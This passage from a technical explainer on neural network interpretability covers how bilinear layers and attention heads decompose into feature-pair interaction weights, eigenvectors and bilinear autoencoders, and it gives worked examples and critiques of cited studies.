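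Correlated features make the list harder to interpret even when the reconstruction is perfect. If two features always fire together in the same proportion, then *z*₁*z*₂, *z*₁² and *z*₂² are proportional to one another, and the model's behavior on ordinary text can't show which product matters. Training a sparse autoencoder also favors replacing such a pair with a single feature, since that leaves fewer features active. An interaction between the two concepts would then appear on the diagonal as a self-interaction, or the list would make it look as if the interaction had taken place in an earlier layer.

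Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, mention two other defects of learned features. These are splitting, where several features share one concept, and absorption, where a general feature fails to fire because a more specific one fires in its place. Splitting turns one interaction into several. If separate features represent "not", "never" and "wasn't", and three others represent kinds of bad event, a single rule about negation becomes nine weights. Absorption can leave gaps, because a pair contributes nothing when one of its features should have fired but didn't.

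A larger dictionary usually reduces the reconstruction error, but the number of pairs grows with the square of its size. A dictionary with 34 million features, like the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, would have nearly 600 trillion pairs for each output feature. If 300 features are active on a given token, about 45,000 pairs could contribute, which is still too many to read one by one. Any usable list has to leave out most pairs, so the explanation depends partly on which ones are kept.

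### Inputs that already have names

Some models don't need a dictionary because their inputs are already interpretable. *Bilinear MLPs for Single-Cell Analysis*, an exploratory blog post, trains a single bilinear layer to identify the type of a mouse pancreas cell from the activity of 10,000 genes. Each cell type has a matrix with one row and one column per gene, and there is no reconstruction error because no dictionary is used. The model was right about 90% of the time on held-out cells, but only about 40% of the time for delta cells.

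Named inputs also let researchers compare the matrix with existing knowledge. The post applies the same method to lung cancer cells treated with various drugs, including Nutlin, which stabilises the protein p53. The highest-ranked genes for Nutlin included MDM2 and CDKN1A, which p53 is known to switch on. Features from a sparse autoencoder can't be checked this way, because there is no comparable record of them outside the model.

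Names don't reduce the number of pairs, however. Ten thousand genes make about 50 million pairs, and the post summarises each matrix by its leading eigenvectors instead of reading individual entries. Its algebra multiplies the output matrix *P* into *W* and *V* separately, which is wrong in general because a weighted sum of products is not the product of two weighted sums. This shortcut would give each output at most two nonzero eigenvalues, like a single hidden unit, but the post finds three informative directions for one drug. The actual analysis therefore probably used the correct sum over the layer's 128 hidden units.

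A named pair is also easy to overinterpret. The post warns that its interaction weights reflect statistical associations useful for prediction, so a large weight between two genes does not show that one regulates the other. Genes that are active in the same cells can predict the same cell type without affecting each other. Attention in Geneformer, a transformer trained on single-cell data, has a related problem. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) compared Geneformer's attention-linked gene pairs with several biological databases. For databases of shared pathways and functions, even the best layers scored between 0.52 and 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

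### Neurons as the units

The other way to avoid a dictionary is to use the model's own neurons, meaning the hidden units of its MLPs. Researchers turned to dictionaries largely because they thought neurons were unsuitable. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. For example, one well-known neuron in an image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

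In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata offered this as a working hypothesis and said that the percentages depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job.

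What a neuron adds to the activation vector matters more for interaction weights than what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel.

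Arora and colleagues compared neurons with dictionary features by studying how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. They replaced the activations of everything outside a chosen set of units with averages and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of it, so circuits made of neurons were about as small as those made of sparse autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of the MLP's output vector instead of its hidden units, and those entries needed circuits about 100 times larger. The evidence for using neurons therefore doesn't justify using the raw coordinates of the interaction matrix.

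Neurons can serve as the input features. As Shone and Dunlap point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), an MLP neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector. That vector can serve as *f*ᵢ, and the activation as *z*ᵢ. Both come from the model itself, with no second network to train. Token embeddings and attention layers also add to a layer's input, and a complete list of pairs has to include them. In the negation circuit, the sentiment of the preceding words can only reach "not" through attention, so a list restricted to neurons at that position could miss half of the AND gate.

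Neurons would simplify the output side even more. If the output to be explained is a single hidden unit of a bilinear layer, with weight vectors *w* and *v*, the interaction weight of input features *i* and *j* is

½[(*w*·*f*ᵢ)(*v*·*f*ⱼ) + (*w*·*f*ⱼ)(*v*·*f*ᵢ)].

We can compute all the weights from two numbers per feature, *w*·*f*ᵢ and *v*·*f*ᵢ. For 2,048 features, we could read two lists with 4,096 numbers in total instead of a grid with 2.1 million distinct entries. This works only when we explain a single unit. A class logit or a dictionary feature usually combines many units, and we need the full grid again when we add them up.

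Researchers disagree about how many neurons we would have to list. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a small selection of its MLP blocks. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks increased the model's loss by only 2.9%. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on the increase in loss to 23 models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed per token, totaled over all layers, rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. If all of these neurons could interact in a late layer, the number of pairs would grow from about 98 million to 41 billion.

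Interference weights would also remain if every neuron had a single clear meaning. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to compress features into overlapping directions in the activation vector that layers read from and write to, but not in the neurons. An interaction matrix takes its input from that vector, where the vectors that neurons add will overlap, so unrelated neurons can still have a large interaction weight.

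The neurons in these studies of language models also belong mostly to gated layers, and bilinear neurons may be harder to describe. A bilinear neuron has a positive activation when *w*·*x* and *v*·*x* are both positive or both negative. The activation function in a gated layer usually weakens the both-negative case, but the two cases count equally in a bilinear layer, so one pole of a neuron could have two unrelated triggers, each needing its own description.

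## Simplifying the matrix with eigenvectors and other decompositions

Dictionaries and neurons both bring a list of features to the interaction matrix from outside. The matrix also has a list of its own. By the spectral theorem, a standard result in linear algebra, a symmetric matrix with *n* rows has *n* eigenvectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another. If we write *v*ᵢ for the eigenvectors and λᵢ for their eigenvalues, then

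*Q* = Σᵢ λᵢ*v*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ,

and the output is

*x*ᵀ*Qx* = Σᵢ λᵢ(*v*ᵢ·*x*)².

Each eigenvector term is an eigenvalue times the squared overlap between the input and the corresponding eigenvector, so no term combines two different eigenvectors. A matrix over 512 inputs has 131,328 distinct entries but only 512 eigenvector terms, which sum exactly to the output. A term with a positive eigenvalue can only raise the output, and one with a negative eigenvalue can only lower it.

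This rewriting doesn't shorten the explanation by itself, because specifying 512 eigenvalues and 512 perpendicular directions still takes 131,328 independent numbers. The explanation gets shorter only if most eigenvalues are close to zero, so that we can drop their terms. Keeping the *k* eigenvalues with the largest absolute values gives the closest match to *Q* among matrices of rank *k*, measured by the squared errors of the entries. It may not give the closest match to the outputs on real data, because a large eigenvalue has little effect if inputs rarely overlap with its eigenvector.

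The AND unit *x*₁*x*₂ has eigenvalues ½ and −½, with corresponding unit eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The input (1, 1) has a squared overlap of 2 with the first eigenvector and 0 with the second, so the output is ½ × 2 = 1. The input (1, 0) has a squared overlap of ½ with each, so the two terms cancel and the output is 0.

| Input | Positive term, ¼(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² | Negative term, −¼(*x*₁ − *x*₂)² | Output |
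|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| (0, 1) | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |

The AND behaviour comes from the negative term, which cancels the positive one unless both inputs are on. Someone who looked only at the positive term would wrongly conclude that either input alone raises the output.

The negation circuit that Pearce and colleagues found works in much the same way. The matrix for the not-good feature has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, nearly equal and opposite. A sentiment feature by itself overlaps about equally with both eigenvectors, so its two terms cancel. When a negation feature is also active, the input moves towards the positive eigenvector and the output rises. If the two features lay exactly midway between the eigenvectors, their interaction weight would be half the difference of the eigenvalues, or 0.64, and the weight of each feature with itself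 would be half the sum, or −0.02. This matches the pattern we saw in the matrix, with strong weights between the groups and negligible weights on the diagonal.

The two terms account for 44% of the variance overall and 58% when the feature was active (the squares of the correlations given earlier, 0.66 and 0.76). The rest comes from the other 510 terms and from the autoencoder's rule of keeping only the 30 strongest features.

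### Strokes and edges in image classifiers

Eigenvectors are easiest to judge in image classifiers, because we can view them as images. Pearce and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format. Each network has a linear map from pixels to activations, a bilinear layer, and a linear map to ten class logits. The researchers computed the eigenvectors for each logit and used the first map's weights to turn them into images.

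Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large. For digits, the leading positive eigenvectors usually show a stroke specific to the class, or sometimes the whole digit. The first two for the digit 5 detect its horizontal top stroke at slightly different positions, and the next two detect the bottom segment. Negative eigenvectors tend to show evidence against the class. For example, the first one for 4 shows a pattern that would probably turn a 4 into a 9.

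The clothing eigenvectors mostly detect edges in particular places, such as the gap between trouser legs. Suppose an eigenvector has positive values in one region and negative values in the region next to it. Its overlap with the image is strongly positive or negative if only one region is bright, and close to zero if both are. Squaring removes the sign, so the term responds to a boundary between the regions whichever side is bright.

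As with the AND unit, looking at one eigenvector at a time can mislead. In an earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues found that the three images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The top negative eigenvector detects a horizontal line through the middle, which a 4 has and a 1 doesn't, so it probably cancels the positive eigenvector's response to 4s.

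The eigenvector pictures also depend on how the network was trained. Without regularisation (measures that discourage overfitting), the eigenvectors put a lot of weight on pixels near the border that are rarely on. Adding random noise to the training images removed this weight and made the eigenvectors look more like digits. In the earlier paper, noise between the layers also raised accuracy on held-out images from 98.05% to 98.34%, so the cleaner eigenvectors probably reflect better generalisation. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, removed much of the long tail of small eigenvalues but barely changed the leading eigenvectors.

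Pearce and colleagues contradict themselves on whether noise also leaves fewer important eigenvectors. They say in the main text that it does and cite an appendix, but in that appendix, noise increased the effective number of eigenvalues and weight decay reduced it. They calculate this number as (Σ|λᵢ|)²/Σλᵢ², which equals *k* when *k* eigenvalues have the same size and the rest are zero. The measurement is better evidence than the remark in the main text.

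Networks of the same size that start from different random weights learn similar eigenvectors. The top ones have a cosine similarity between 0.8 and 0.9, and the similarity increases with network size. Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit reduces accuracy very little.

*Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (Abohwo and Mosen, 2025) obtained similar pictures from a gated layer whose activation function keeps the sign of its input and flattens out for large values. The layer's most important eigenvectors had a similarity of about 0.95 to those of a bilinear layer, and the similarity was never less than 0.5. A few eigenvalues dominated in these networks too. However, because the gate is not linear, the eigenvector terms computed from the weights only approximate the output.

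Eigenvector terms can also help explain a single mistake. Pearce and colleagues examined a handwritten 2 that their network classified as a 7. The network recognises a 2 mostly by its curved top and the line along its bottom, and this image had only part of each. Its flat top stroke and steep diagonal matched the leading eigenvector for 7 more closely, and the negative terms made little difference. In another image, a badly drawn 5 that the network classified correctly, the negative terms decided the result. The positive terms were about the same for 5, 6 and 8, but the negative terms lowered the logit for 5 the least. The arithmetic is exact in both cases, but the descriptions of what each eigenvector detects are people's interpretations of pictures.

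### How many eigenvectors a language feature needs

A language model's eigenvectors can't be viewed in this way, so most of the evidence is numerical. Pearce and colleagues used three bilinear models: the six-layer story model, and two models with 162 million and 335 million parameters trained on web text. In each model, they took the autoencoder features in the output of an MLP about two thirds of the way through and computed the eigenvectors of each feature's interaction matrix. They then measured how well the leading terms predicted the feature's activation.

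The average correlation was around 0.65 with a single eigenvector, and most features had a correlation above 0.75 with two. The approximation was usually good for strong activations, and the low correlations generally came from features that only fire weakly. This is encouraging because an output feature could in principle need hundreds of terms.

A correlation of 0.75 still leaves 44% of the variance unexplained. Pearce and colleagues also counted only the tokens on which the feature was active, since they regard the correlations for inactive features as mostly noise. The results therefore show how well a few terms predict the strength of an active feature, but not how often those terms would predict activity when the feature is inactive.

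The result also depends on the autoencoder. In the earlier test of training time, the mean correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59 as training time increased. The features from short runs fell into two distinct groups, one that two eigenvectors approximated well and one that they approximated badly, but this division disappeared in longer runs. Even after the longest run, the mean with two eigenvectors was below the 0.65 that the main experiment reached with one. The dictionary in this test was larger, with 16 features per activation entry, so we can't assume that the main result applies to dictionaries of every size.

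The earlier paper looked at what individual eigenvectors respond to in a one-layer story model, using the word "swim" as the output. At first the eigenvectors mostly picked up grammar that applies to any verb, so Pearce and colleagues subtracted the average direction of nine other verbs, such as "run" and "climb". One of the positive eigenvectors then responded to stories about aquatic animals, and one of the negative ones to water that nobody swims in, such as rain, puddles and baths.

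The strongest negative eigenvector was more surprising, because it lowered the logit of "swim" in contexts full of words related to swimming. Pearce and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that the attention layer already predicts "swim" from those words, and that the MLP cancels this crude prediction and replaces it with a better one.

### Whether eigenvectors are the right units

The exactness of the sum is one argument for treating eigenvectors as the layer's real units. Another comes from the way networks learn. Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, consider a layer that is learning a target interaction matrix in very small steps, starting from small weights. The loss is half the sum of the squared differences between the two matrices' entries. Suppose the learned matrix already has the same eigenvectors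 as the target. Then the learned strength *c*ᵢ of each one changes at the rate

−(*a*ᵢ² + *b*ᵢ²)(*c*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ),

where *s*ᵢ is the target strength, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ measure how strongly the layer's two weight matrices already represent that direction. No other eigenvector's strength appears in the expression. Nema and colleagues conclude that the layer learns each component separately, and that we could therefore remove one without disturbing the others.

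The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the learned eigenvectors line up with the target's, and on a loss that compares matrices directly, whereas real training compares outputs on data. Even if the inputs are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, the average squared error in the output is twice the sum of the squared differences between the matrices' entries, plus the square of Σᵢ(*c*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ). This extra term connects all the strengths, and correlated inputs would connect them further. Even if the argument held for real networks, it would only show that training finds the target's eigenvectors, which people might still be unable to understand.

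Eigenvectors may also fail to match a model's features, for several reasons. The first is that the theorem makes them perpendicular whatever the model has learned. Suppose a layer responds to two features, *f*₁ = (1, 0) and *f*₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and outputs (*f*₁·*x*)² + (*f*₂·*x*)². The features aren't perpendicular, so they can't both be eigenvectors. The matrix has eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4, with eigenvectors along *f*₁ + *f*₂ and *f*₁ − *f*₂. A researcher would find a strong blend of the two features and a weaker contrast between them, rather than the features the layer was designed around.

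Superposition makes the mismatch worse, because an interaction matrix can't have more eigenvectors than the activation vector has entries. Pearce and colleagues expect this to matter most when many eigenvalues are large. In the earlier paper, they also warn that one feature may be split among several eigenvectors, which we would then have to interpret together.

Whether two directions are at right angles also depends on the units in which we measure the inputs. For *x*₁*x*₂, suppose we record the first input as *y* = 2*x*₁ and halve the weight to compensate. The layer now computes ½*yx*₂, which is the same function, but the eigenvectors point along *y* + *x*₂ and *y* − *x*₂, or 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ and 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ in the old units. The original input (1, 0) now produces terms of ½ and −½ instead of ¼ and −¼, so the explanation of the output has changed even though the total is still zero.

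Ties between eigenvalues are another problem. The function *x*₁² + *x*₂² has two eigenvalues equal to 1, and any two perpendicular directions in the plane will serve as its eigenvectors. A near tie gives a definite answer, but an unstable one. If the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.99, changing the two off-diagonal entries from 0 to 0.01 rotates the eigenvectors by about 32 degrees while hardly changing the outputs. The plane that the two eigenvectors span can be much better determined than either of them. (The eigenvalues ½ and −½ of the AND unit are not a tie, because they have opposite signs.)

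Neuroscientists have faced a similar choice when fitting low-rank models to the responses of biological neurons. One method in *A Low-Rank Method for Characterizing High-Level Neural Computations* replaces the few components that the model finds with new combinations of them, fitted so that the neuron's response resembles a logical AND or OR. The fit can get stuck in a poor solution, so the procedure repeats it from random starting points until 50 attempts in a row bring no improvement. A comparable approach for interaction matrices would keep the subspace of the leading eigenvectors and use other evidence to choose directions within it.

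Another difficulty is that squaring discards the sign of the overlap. An input and its exact opposite produce the same term, so a single eigenvector can respond to two unrelated patterns. In the earlier digit model, one eigenvector for the digit 1 showed a 1 with one slant in its positive part and a 1 with another slant in its negative part. We can separate such cases by recording the sign of *v*ᵢ·*x* for each input, but we can't tell from the eigenvalue when this is necessary.

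The sign really is irrelevant in the puzzle with the hidden target image, where the network had to accept both the target and its negative. Pearce and colleagues found one large positive eigenvalue, with the others at or near zero. One part of its eigenvector matched the target and the other matched the target's negative, which revealed the rule without any training data. An earlier solution had needed the dataset and a hint about what to look for. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the puzzle's original network was not bilinear and Pearce and colleagues had to train a new one that was.

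An eigenvector can also mix meanings without any change of sign. The top positive eigenvector for "swim" responded both to phrases like "love to", which a verb could follow, and to text about characters putting on clothes, where "swim" could begin "swimsuit". Pearce and colleagues use a thought experiment to explain why such mixtures should be common. If every digit appeared in only one quarter of the image, a single eigenvector could contain four unrelated patterns, one for each quarter, because no image would activate two of them together. Many features of language also rarely occur together. They conclude that eigenvectors alone won't give units with a single meaning, and suggest combining them with learned dictionaries.

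### When there is no output to explain

So far we have always started from an output direction, such as a logit, but in the middle of a network there may be no obvious direction to choose. Explaining each output separately also gives each one its own set of eigenvectors. For the ten digit classes, this produces ten overlapping sets without a common set of vectors to describe them all.

The higher-order singular value decomposition finds output directions from the bilinear tensor itself. The simplest version flattens each output's interaction matrix into one long row and stacks the rows. For the story model, this gives a table with 512 rows and 262,144 columns. An ordinary singular value decomposition then writes the table as a sum of components. Each component has an output direction, an interaction matrix and a singular value, which measures the component's size. The output directions are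 perpendicular to one another, and so are the flattened matrices. Each interaction matrix is still symmetric, so we can break it down into eigenvectors as before.

Pearce and colleagues applied this to the digit classifier. The largest component separated 1, 4 and 7, which have a strong vertical stroke, from digits dominated by a horizontal stroke, mainly 5. The next largest depended on the orientation of the top stroke. Some components mostly concerned one digit, and the smaller ones were harder to describe. They found that, with only ten classes, the results were no easier to interpret than separate eigenvectors for each digit. They expect the method to be more useful when a layer has many outputs, though it also requires more computation.

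The method still has the problems of ties and imposed right angles, which now affect the output directions too. It also ranks components by the size of the weights, so a component that the model rarely uses can come first.

### Learning units that are already quadratic

Bilinear autoencoders learn their units from data and don't require them to be orthogonal. They decompose a model's activations rather than a layer's weights, so they can be trained on any model, including one with ordinary MLPs. However, they describe what the activations contain but don't show how a layer computes its output.

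Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, applied the method to language models. Each unit in their basic version is a product of two weighted sums,

*z*ᵢ = (*l*ᵢ·*x*)(*r*ᵢ·*x*),

just like a hidden unit in a bilinear layer. An ordinary sparse autoencoder tries to reproduce the activation vector *x*. A bilinear one tries to reproduce *X* = *xx*ᵀ, the table of all products of two entries of *x*. It adds up the units' own matrices, weighted by their activations, and the training objective is to minimise

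‖Σᵢ *z*ᵢ*l*ᵢ*r*ᵢᵀ − *X*‖² + α Σᵢ density(*z*ᵢ).

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second part penalizes units that are active on many tokens, and α sets the weight of this penalty. The density of a unit over a batch of *n* tokens is (‖*z*ᵢ‖₁/‖*z*ᵢ‖₂ − 1)/(√*n* − 1), where ‖*z*ᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its activations and ‖*z*ᵢ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The density is 0 if the unit fires on only one token and 1 if it fires equally strongly on all of them. Shrinking all the activations by the same factor doesn't change the density, so the penalty doesn't simply push them all towards zero.

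Dooms and Gauderis trained their autoencoders on one layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model whose activation vectors have 1,024 entries. An autoencoder with 16,384 units can't copy all 524,800 distinct products of two entries, so it has to find regularities in them. Dooms and Gauderis were able to reduce the density from 0.6 to 0.2 without making the reconstruction worse.

Dooms and Gauderis were mainly interested in concepts that occupy a manifold, meaning a curve or surface in activation space, where a single direction isn't enough. In one version, another weight matrix groups units that work together, and the eigenvectors of a group's combined matrix give the three dimensions for plotting it. In one group, the first digits of years formed a circle. Dooms and Gauderis inspected about 50 candidates and published the most interesting ones. Most of the concepts they saw were linear, but roughly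 half of the plots also showed some nonlinear structure.

Quadratic units can mix meanings too. Dooms and Gauderis also plotted the first four units of an autoencoder, without hand-picking them. One responded to words like "global" and "international" on one side and to "believe", "think" and "feel" on the other.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) compares three kinds of unit on the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5. Atomic units are built from a single direction. Composite units combine a few products from a shared pool, and only 0.1% of the possible combining weights can be nonzero. Quadratic units can combine the products freely. In every layer tested, the quadratic units gave the best reconstruction and the atomic units gave the worst.

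Five dimensions were enough to capture most composite units, while the unrestricted quadratic units consistently needed many more, so simple units appeared only when the training required them. The limit on combining weights also leaves an average of about 16 products per composite unit, so most of these units had to be low-rank compared with the 1,024 dimensions available. The five-dimension result is narrower than it looks, but it suggests that many concepts need more than one dimension.

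Both papers report lower errors than an ordinary sparse autoencoder in most comparisons, after adjusting for the different target. But the ordinary autoencoders were limited to 50 active units per token in the first paper and 32 in the second. Bilinear units have no cutoff and are almost never exactly zero, which gives them an advantage in reconstruction.

The 2026 paper's most important result for interpretation comes from comparing autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty. Individual units agreed by just 15–50%, but the overall subspaces agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. This is the same difficulty as a tie between eigenvalues, on a larger scale. Dooms and Gauderis argue that agreement between subspaces matters more, because any combination of bilinear units is still a quadratic function that we can analyse. That is reasonable for describing the whole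 space, but it doesn't help someone whose explanation names a particular unit, since another training run may not contain that unit. Neither paper tests whether intervening on the units changes the language model's behaviour.

Reconstructing *xx*ᵀ also loses the overall sign of the activations, because *x* and −*x* have the same products. The 2026 paper presents this as an advantage when a model stores one concept along both ends of a direction, because an ordinary autoencoder needs two units for that concept. Losing the sign would be a drawback for a direction with praise at one end and criticism at the other. *PolySAE* (2026) avoids the problem by keeping the linear encoder of an ordinary sparse autoencoder, so each unit still responds to a direction with a definite sign. Its decoder adds products of two and three unit activations to the usual weighted sum, so the interactions are between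 features that already have their own descriptions.

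## Attention scores and similarity scores as sums over feature pairs

A bilinear layer multiplies two linear projections of the same vector. An attention head also multiplies two projections, but of vectors at two different positions in the text. Models that score the similarity of two inputs, such as a photo and a caption, do much the same with a vector from each input. The result is again a sum over pairs of features, but the two features in a pair belong to different vectors and have different roles.

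### The matrix inside an attention head

Each attention layer contains several heads with their own weights. To decide how much position *t* should take from position *s*, a head computes a query *Gx*ₜ from the activation vector at *t* and a key *Hx*ₛ from the one at *s*. The attention score is their dot product,

(*Gx*ₜ)·(*Hx*ₛ) = *x*ₜᵀ*G*ᵀ*Hx*ₛ = *x*ₜᵀ*Bx*ₛ,

where *B* = *G*ᵀ*H*. Models usually divide the score by the square root of the query's length, and we can include that factor in *B*.

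The rows of *B* correspond to features at the querying position, and the columns to features at the other position. We can't symmetrise *B* as we did for a bilinear layer, because *x*ₜ and *x*ₛ are different vectors. Suppose the only nonzero entry is in the row for "then" and the column for "If". The head attends from "then" to an earlier "If", but not from "If" to an earlier "then". Averaging *B* with its transpose would make it attend in both cases.

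Queries and keys have far fewer entries than activation vectors, so *B* has low rank. Its rank is at most the head dimension, the number of entries in a query (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, 2026). In GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, *B* has 768 rows and columns but a rank of at most 64. A singular value decomposition therefore splits the score into at most 64 terms, each multiplying the extent of *x*ₜ along a query direction by the extent of *x*ₛ along a key direction. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) used this structure to trace signals between GPT-2's heads in a task where the model must work out which of two people receives something. Singular vectors have the same weakness as eigenvectors, since they are perpendicular whatever the model has learned.

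To get named pairs, we write both activation vectors in terms of dictionary features. Let *z*ᵢ be the activation of feature *i* at position *t*, *z*′ⱼ the activation of feature *j* at position *s*, and *m* the constant vector that most dictionaries add to every reconstruction. Multiplying out gives

Σᵢ Σⱼ *z*ᵢ*z*′ⱼ(*f*ᵢᵀ*Bf*ⱼ) + Σⱼ *z*′ⱼ(*m*ᵀ*Bf*ⱼ) + Σᵢ *z*ᵢ(*f*ᵢᵀ*Bm*) + *m*ᵀ*Bm*.

The interaction weight *f*ᵢᵀ*Bf*ⱼ belongs to an ordered pair, with *i* on the query side and *j* on the key side, so its contribution has no factor of 2. The other three terms involve the constant, or bias. Reconstruction errors at either position add more terms, as they did for bilinear layers.

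The table below uses invented numbers to compare the attention scores from the final "Aunt" in "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" to two earlier positions. The query has a "title" feature with activation 2, "Sally" has a "name" feature with activation 3, and "visiting" has a "verb" feature with activation 1. The interaction weight is 0.5 for title and name and −0.2 for title and verb.

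| Term | Key at "Sally" | Key at "visiting" |
|---|---|---|
| Query feature × key feature | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 1 × (−0.2) = −0.4 |
| Query bias × key feature | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Query feature × key bias | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Query bias × key bias | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Score | 4.4 | 0.8 |

### Why a score is not yet attention

The head turns scores into attention weights with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the weights sum to 1. If these were the only two positions, "Sally" would get 97% of the attention.

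The third and fourth rows of the table have no effect on this result, because they add the same amount to every position's score and softmax depends only on differences between scores. The second row does matter, because it makes the head favor certain keys whatever the query contains. Since only differences matter, the sign of a score means little by itself. Liu and Deng found that average scores between features were almost always negative in Llama-3.1-8B, but this doesn't by itself show that the features repel one another.

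Positions also compete. Suppose the text contains another name with the same score of 4.4. The share going to "Sally" falls from 97% to 49%, although none of its pair contributions has changed. The effect of a pair also depends on the other pairs. Raising a score by 1 can move a position's share from 50% to 73%, but a position that already has 97% only goes up to 99%. The list of pairs therefore sums exactly to the score but not to the attention weight. (Some experimental models replace softmax with a product of two patterns, partly to avoid this problem.)

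The logarithm of the ratio between two positions' attention weights exactly equals the difference between their scores. We can therefore explain why a head attended more to "Sally" than to "visiting" by subtracting the list of contributions for "visiting" from the list for "Sally". Explaining why it attended to "Sally" at all requires the lists for every position. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) computes these lists but has no automatic way to find the important negative contributions.

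Two other parts of a transformer change the matrix itself. Most models rescale the activation vector before computing queries and keys, by a factor that depends on the whole vector. We can treat this factor as a constant on a given input, but an unrelated feature can still weaken every pair by making the vector longer. Liu and Deng instead normalise each feature separately, which is an approximation. They compared the resulting ranking of features with one computed without normalisation, across 128 heads of Gemma-2-9B. The average rank correlation in each layer was between 0.88 and 0.99, so normalising the features made little difference to their ranking. This comparison did not use the factors that the model applies to real text.

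Many models also use RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. If *R*ₛ₋ₜ is the rotation for the distance between two positions, the matrix becomes *G*ᵀ*R*ₛ₋ₜ*H*, so each head has a different interaction matrix for each distance. A pair of features can have a large weight when the tokens are neighbours and a small or negative one when they are far apart. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View*, a blog post, looks for a way to keep one fixed matrix despite the rotation. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 both use RoPE, but Liu and Deng's formula leaves it out, so strictly its weights describe a position attending to itself.

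### Looking for the pairs that direct attention

A head has far more feature pairs than anyone can read. A dictionary for GPT-2 small with 24,576 features gives 604 million ordered pairs per head. Each pair's weight is computed from the head's query-key matrix, which is 768 by 768 with rank 64 and so has only 94,208 independent numbers, about one for every 6,400 weights. Interference weights are therefore likely to be common here too.

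Liu and Deng tried to find important features from the weights alone. In two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, they computed the weight of every pair of dictionary features in the heads of the next layer. They then applied softmax to each row, treating it as one feature's attention scores over all the others. They define a query specialist as a feature that gives over 95% of its attention to its top ten keys in at least one head. A key hub is a feature that receives, on average, more than 25% of the attention of the ten queries that attend to it most. In an average layer of Gemma-2-9B, 54% of features were query specialists and 6% were key hubs, compared with 10% and 1% in Llama.

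This competition doesn't happen in the model, where softmax compares positions rather than features and each position's score combines many pairs. Liu and Deng also point out that only a few hundred features might be active on real text, while their calculation makes each feature compete with the entire dictionary.

They tested the results with ablations on real text. For each flagged feature, they ran the prompt on which it fires most strongly, subtracted the feature from the activation vector, and measured how the relevant head's attention changed. As a control, they removed an unflagged feature that fired at the same position, with a decoder direction of about the same length. Removing a query specialist changed the head's attention more than removing its control in 93–100% of comparisons, and the median ratio of the specialist's effect to the control's ranged from 43 to 2,161 across layers.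 For key hubs, the median ratio was between 9 and 37. The absolute effect of removing a hub was small, with a median change of at most 0.003 in the average attention from later positions.

These ratios probably overstate the difference. The controls matched the flagged features in decoder direction length but not necessarily in activation, and each flagged feature was at its peak activation. Liu and Deng also measured both effects in the head where the flagged feature had scored highest. The experiment still shows that the weights can identify features that influence attention. It doesn't test any particular pair, because each ablation removes one feature and all of its pairs.

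Kamath and colleagues started from individual prompts instead and ranked the contributions to a head's score in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activation vectors at every layer and included the bias and the reconstruction error in their expansion. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the model correctly predicts "Sally". The heads that carry the name forward attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. The researchers reduced the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only where these heads compute their attention scores. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally".

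They had to intervene on between 3% and 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head compensates. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions.

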